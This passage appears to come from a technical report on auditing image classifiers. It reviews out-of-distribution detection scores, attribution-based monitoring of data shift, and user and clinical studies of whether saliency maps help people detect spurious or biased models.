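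*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, with results broadly similar to earlier ones. On the transformers, GradNorm was statistically tied for best in only one setting, where the network was trained on TinyImageNet and the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images. Scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at finding the network's ordinary mistakes on both architectures. The best score for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the network and on how different the images were.

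Researchers are still developing ways to detect shifted inputs from gradients and attributions. *NERO* (2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to the prediction, then compares the pattern with the average for each class. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) proposes a gradient-based detector for ImageNet classifiers, and *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) adapts gradient norms to find documents that a search system was not trained for.

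### When the unfamiliar part doesn't look like the target

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result for medical audits. They tested 40 detection methods, including GradNorm and GAIA-A, on images containing unfamiliar objects such as ink marks. Most methods detected an object better when its colour resembled what the network had learned to examine. On photographs of skin lesions, which are reddish, these methods detected red ink more easily than black ink, even though black ink looks less like a lesion.

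To check the cause, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, then added a small square to the test images. They tried to detect the altered images with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. Hearts are bright in ordinary X-rays, and the AUROC was about 6% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, darker squares became easier to detect than brighter ones. An unfamiliar hospital tag could therefore be harder to detect if it looks nothing like a joint.

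Colour mattered less for methods that use the network's output or second-to-last layer, the group in which they place GradNorm and GAIA-A. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for methods that use features from hidden layers. But on colour charts beside skin lesions, none of the 13 methods in the first group had an AUROC above 0.77, while four of the hidden-layer methods exceeded 0.95 on charts of a similar colour.

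### A class missing from the training data

Images from a missing class are the kind of unfamiliar input that these scores are meant to detect. The near group for the full ImageNet contains photographs from categories that the network never trained on. On this group, the AUROC was 0.73 for GradNorm and 0.76 for the highest probability. Both are better than nearly all the missing-class results from Denain and Steinhardt's comparison of visualisations with reference models, although the tests used different classes and networks.

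A score at this level is little use for picking out individual images. Suppose 50 photographs of Welsh springer spaniels, a breed the network has never seen, are mixed with 49,950 ordinary photographs, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5% of the ordinary photographs would produce about 2,500 false alarms. It would catch about 13 of the 50 spaniels if the score is the network's highest class probability, or 11 if it is GradNorm. Spaniels may well be harder to detect than the average category.

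Averaging the scores over all 50 spaniels would help a lot, because much of the random variation would cancel out. The auditor would still have to separate the effect from ordinary differences in difficulty between classes. She would also need to know which photographs show spaniels, and if she knows that, she can measure the network's accuracy on them directly. A normal ImageNet network is right about three quarters of the time. If that were its chance of being right on every spaniel, it would get five in a row wrong only about once in 1,000 tries, whereas a network that cannot predict the class would always get all five wrong. Accuracy per class is therefore a much stronger test, and it needs only a handful of labelled images.

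The same check would also show that the network trained on blurred faces is less accurate on harmonicas, though a partial loss of accuracy takes more images to establish than a complete one.

Scores for unfamiliar inputs make more sense when nobody has labelled the data or anticipated the missing category. The engineer could sort a year of X-rays by score and ask a radiologist to look at the most unusual ones. Even then, a small test can make a method look better than it is. Anthony and colleagues tested GradNorm on an unseen kind of defect, ink on metal nuts, and its AUROC was about 0.60. With only 16 inked nuts and 71 normal ones, a useless score could easily do as well. On pills, GradNorm reached 0.79 to 0.80, which is unlikely to be chance, but using the model's highest predicted probability as the score reached 0.78.

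### When the data change but the model's use of them does not

None of these scores shows how a change in the data affects the model's reasoning. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing attributions before and after the change. The data are tables in which each column is a feature. The attributions are Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

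Consider a model that adds two measurements, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, and ignores a third, $x_3$, such as the scanner's internal temperature. If the features are independent and each averages zero in the training data, the attributions are simply $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0:

| Patient | Input | Attributions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 3 |
| The unused feature rises | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | 3 |
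| The two measurements swap values | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |

When $x_3$ rises, a monitor on the inputs would raise an alarm even though the model behaves exactly as before, while a monitor on the attributions would not. When the two measurements swap values, the prediction stays the same but the model reaches it differently, and this change is visible only in the attributions and the inputs.

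Mougan and colleagues confirmed the first case with 50,000 simulated samples. They raised a feature the model did not use by one standard deviation, and statistical tests detected a change in the inputs but none in the predictions or the attributions. In another simulation, they kept the distribution of each feature the same but introduced a correlation of 0.2 between two features that the model multiplies together. Tests on each feature separately detected no change, but the attributions clearly changed.

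One way to monitor a real model is to compute attributions for held-out data and for new data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's AUROC is about 0.5 on attributions not used to train it, the model is using its features much as before. If the AUROC is higher, the classifier's weights show which features account for the difference. A change in the distribution of predictions always implies a change in the attributions, because the attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) covers this in more detail and confirms that the attributions can change without a change in the distribution of predictions.

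The second classifier can still miss a real change. Mougan and colleagues restrict it to linear models, which respond mainly to changes in the average. If $x_1$ became twice as variable around the same average, its attributions would too, but a linear classifier could barely detect the change. An auditor could use a more flexible classifier, but it would be harder to interpret. False alarms are also possible because some ways of computing Shapley values assign importance to an unused feature if it is correlated with a used one.

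They also tried the method on US census data, using a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, the attributions had changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where the main difference was in citizenship status. The result is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the model had become less accurate in Puerto Rico.

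Mougan and colleagues left open whether the method works for images. A column in a table records the same feature for every person, but the same pixel can show a dog in one photograph and grass in the next, so comparing its attributions across photographs is of little use. Knee X-rays taken from a standard position might be aligned well enough to compare attributions by region, as OSCAR does to find shortcuts.

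The method also cannot detect a change in which answer is correct for a given input. If doctors adopted a stricter definition of arthritis, the engineer's X-rays, her network's predictions and its attributions would all stay the same while its accuracy fell. She would need X-rays labelled under the new definition to detect the drop.

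## What human reviewers conclude from the maps

Most of the results so far come from scoring maps by computer, but in an audit a person often looks at the maps and decides whether the model is fit to use. The engineer with the knee X-rays could see a bright patch on the hospital tag and still approve the network. She might not realise what the patch means, or she might recognise the fault but give it less weight than a page of correct predictions.

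To measure what reviewers conclude from the maps, some researchers ask them whether they would recommend the model. Others ask them to name the features it relies on, predict its output on new images, or make a diagnosis with its help. The choice of question matters because a reviewer can read a map correctly and still recommend a biased model. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit to deploy even when they knew it was biased.

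Asking people what they think of the maps is even less informative. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification as a result. Such ratings can't show whether the students would have noticed a defective model. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, lists seven studies of medical imaging. Four of them found that explanations raised trust, which is good only if the model is trustworthy.

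### Fifty-four quality testers

For their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, through a university mailing list. Each acted as a quality tester for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, then said whether the model was ready to sell, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

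The five conditions included a normal model, a model with a randomly reset last layer, a model trained on randomised labels, and the normal model classifying dog breeds it had never seen. The fifth was a spurious model, trained on images of dogs pasted onto a background specific to their breed, such as blue sky for every Chihuahua.

| Map | Normal model, median | Spurious model, median | Normal model, mean | Spurious model, mean |
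|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People rejected the other defective models more firmly (the medians for randomised labels were 1 or 2), but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They had less evidence against the spurious model, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training images, so its predictions were presumably mostly right.

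With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the spurious model's mean rating was still 1.5 to 1.8 points below the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues describe the testers as uncertain because the ratings varied widely and some people recommended the model anyway. For all three kinds of map, most testers said that the part of the image they expected was not highlighted. Many had evidently seen the problem, so some of the failures must have come from how they weighed it.

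Integrated gradients did not help reviewers, since the defective model scored slightly higher than the normal one. An auditor who tested only integrated gradients would have concluded that maps are useless to people, whereas one who tested only SmoothGrad would have been fairly optimistic.

The study had no group without maps, so the lower ratings are harder to interpret. The testers could see the odd backgrounds in the photographs themselves and might have marked the model down for those. The maps must have had some influence, because the spurious model's mean rating depended on which map people saw. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like. Someone who can't grade arthritis would find wrong predictions harder to spot.

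### Two hundred reviewers, half of them warned

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added the missing control group. They randomly divided 200 people into two groups and warned one of them about possible spurious signals. About half of the 200 had trained a model before. The task was again to rate dog-breed classifiers on the five-point scale, with the help of SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores or a list of the most influential training images. The control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings:

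| Shown to reviewers | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Reviewers conclusively rejected the spurious model only when they had been warned and were using TCAV. For SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither median, which is discouraging given that the paper's similarity scores suggest that maps do highlight a visible cue.

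The control group gave the spurious model a 4 with or without the warning, so reviewers didn't detect the fault from predictions alone, even when told there might be one. All three explanations lowered the unwarned reviewers' median rating by a point compared with the control group, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. But the influential training images also made reviewers more doubtful of the normal model, so these images didn't help them tell the two models apart.

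TCAV's success is also less clear than it looks. The warning lowered its users' median rating by one point for both the spurious model and the normal one, so it may have made them stricter rather than better at telling the models apart. Unwarned TCAV users gave the spurious model a 3 and the normal one a 4, so a review organiser could get a similar result without any warning by treating a 3 as a rejection. The same rule would work for SmoothGrad.

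These comparisons are only suggestive because medians on a five-point scale are coarse. If six of eleven reviewers choose 3 and five choose 4, the median is 3, but it becomes 4 if one of the six switches to 4. Reviewers also may not treat the step from 4 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 2.

A median rating doesn't show what share of reviewers would reject the model. Eleven reviewers who all choose 3 have the same median as five who choose 1, one who chooses 3 and five who choose 5. Nobody in the first panel rejects the model, but 45% of the second panel do. If each reviewer has a 45% chance of rejecting a defective model, at least one of three independent reviewers will reject it 83% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of rejecting a normal model, at least one of the three will reject a normal model 27% of the time. An auditor therefore needs the rejection rates for both defective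 and normal models.

### Predicting what the model will do

People did considerably better when researchers asked them to predict the model's behaviour. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran online experiments with 1,150 people. One of the tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, a well-known example from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage meant that they had to have learned the model's rule. Each person did this three times, and the table gives the share of correct answers in the last round:

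| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaf species | ImageNet, half of the images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy on the biased classifier by 21 percentage points, although no one had told them to look at the background. This is probably the best evidence that maps can help people discover a spurious feature. The feature was easy to find because a single visible region explained nearly all of the model's decisions. On ImageNet, where the errors had many different causes, no map helped much, and people who saw Grad-CAM did slightly worse than people who saw no map.

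The unrelated map highlighted whatever stood out in the photograph. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports the same experiment, suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That fits the ImageNet result, but the unrelated map made hardly any difference on huskies and wolves, and on leaves it gave slightly better results than no explanation.

Sixt and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation with a simpler aid, a grid of 50 images sorted by a classifier's output. The classifier distinguished two invented animals by the position of their legs, but also relied on their colour and, to a lesser extent, on the shape of their blocks. Participants had to mark which attributes were relevant to the classifier. Some saw the grid, while others saw automatically discovered concepts or altered images that showed what would change the output.

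The 240 participants did better with the grid than with the concepts, and about as well as with the altered images, although the altered images helped them identify some attributes more accurately. The study didn't test saliency maps, but a heat map could not easily have separated an animal's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. The grid takes almost no effort to make, so an auditor should probably look at one before opening any maps.

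### Clinicians working with a flawed model

In hospitals, people usually read these maps to diagnose a patient rather than to audit the model. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) surveyed radiologists and found that bias from a model's training was a primary concern among senior ones. Clinical trials give some idea of whether heat maps would alert radiologists to that bias.

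The largest is by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others, and about half also saw heat maps. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density. The table shows the change from a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points:

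| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out that they recovered more than half of the loss. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with heat maps to argue that explanations can make errors harder to detect. But accuracy fell further without heat maps, so the trial shows that they were an inadequate safeguard, not that they did harm.

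A smaller study by Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found some evidence of harm. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave a verdict on the plain image, again after seeing a model's Grad-CAM map, and again after seeing the model's diagnosis, which was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. On examinations with a real abnormality, average accuracy across the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the map and rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

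Most of the fall came from the students, who fell from 63.3% to 50.7%, while qualified radiographers fell from 68.4% to 64.5%. The students also reported changing their minds after seeing a heat map more often than the radiographers did (23.5% of the time, against 14.3%). The result is based on nine abnormal examinations, and over 40% of participants took part on a phone, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

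Other trials with specialists are more encouraging. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists to 82.7%, from 79.9% with AI predictions alone. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The explanations imitated the way dermatologists reason, so the result may not apply to heat maps alone. An earlier trial, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, reported gains in trust and confidence but no significant gain in accuracy over predictions alone.

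In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. Some of the improvement could come from reading the same images twice. The model's maps mostly agreed with the tumours that radiologists had outlined, so the study shows that good maps can help doctors find tumours, but not that maps would help them notice a bad model.

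A radiologist might reasonably distrust any prediction whose saliency map highlights the wrong part of the body. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested an automated version of this rule in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH chest X-rays, then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, using X-rays from the training hospital and from other hospitals in the USA and Vietnam.

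Adding this measure to the model's confidence raised the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.011. For the convolutional network, a well-placed map was associated with correct answers at one hospital and with errors at another. A person might notice something that the measure misses, but a radiologist who learned to trust well-placed maps at one hospital could be wrong to do so at the next.

### Running a review

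Telling reviewers which cues to look for is the only obvious precaution that these studies have tested directly, in the randomised comparison of 2022. The warning was followed by a clear rejection only with TCAV, and it had no effect on the SmoothGrad medians. Giving a warning still takes little effort, and the engineer's reviewers can hardly be expected to know that a hospital tag matters unless someone explains why. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) are a useful model because they explain spurious features with the example of wolves and snow before asking people to mark suspicious concepts. The 2022 study didn't compare a general warning like this with one that names the exact cue.

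A review should also include models that the organiser knows to be normal and models she knows to be defective, without telling the reviewers which are which. Researchers use such models to measure how well people do, but none of these studies tested whether including them improves a real audit, so the case for it rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose that one in five submitted models is defective and a reviewer rejects 80% of the defective ones. If the reviewer also rejects half of the normal ones, a rejected model has only a 29% chance of being defective. If the reviewer rejects a tenth of the normal ones, the chance is 67%. The organiser needs known normal models to find out which case applies. She can make defective ones by planting the suspected cue in a copy of the training data.

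*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that people find a model's output easier to predict when it matches their own expectations. If every wolf in a prediction test stands in snow, a reviewer who simply recognises wolves will appear to understand a model that detects snow. The test should therefore include some wolves on grass.

Recording a reviewer's verdict before and after they see the map shows what the map changed. Rainey and colleagues did this. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* also did, with 20 radiologists who assessed lung nodules before and after seeing AI recommendations. The method is a well-tried way to measure such changes, but these studies don't show that committing to a first verdict makes the final one better.

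A first verdict at least preserves the reviewer's own opinion, which a model's advice can easily displace. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced radiologists.

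Some studies always show reviewers the same images first without explanations and then with them. Colin and colleagues object that reviewers can change their verdicts just because they look a second time. A second group that looks twice but never sees a map would separate the effect of the second look from the effect of the map, and a third group could see a map unrelated to the model.

The organiser should also ask reviewers two separate questions: what the model relies on, and whether it is fit to use. The pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues suggest that people can answer the first correctly and still approve the model. If a reviewer writes "hospital tag" but still rates the network's fitness for use as 4, the engineer can test whether the network relies on the tag.
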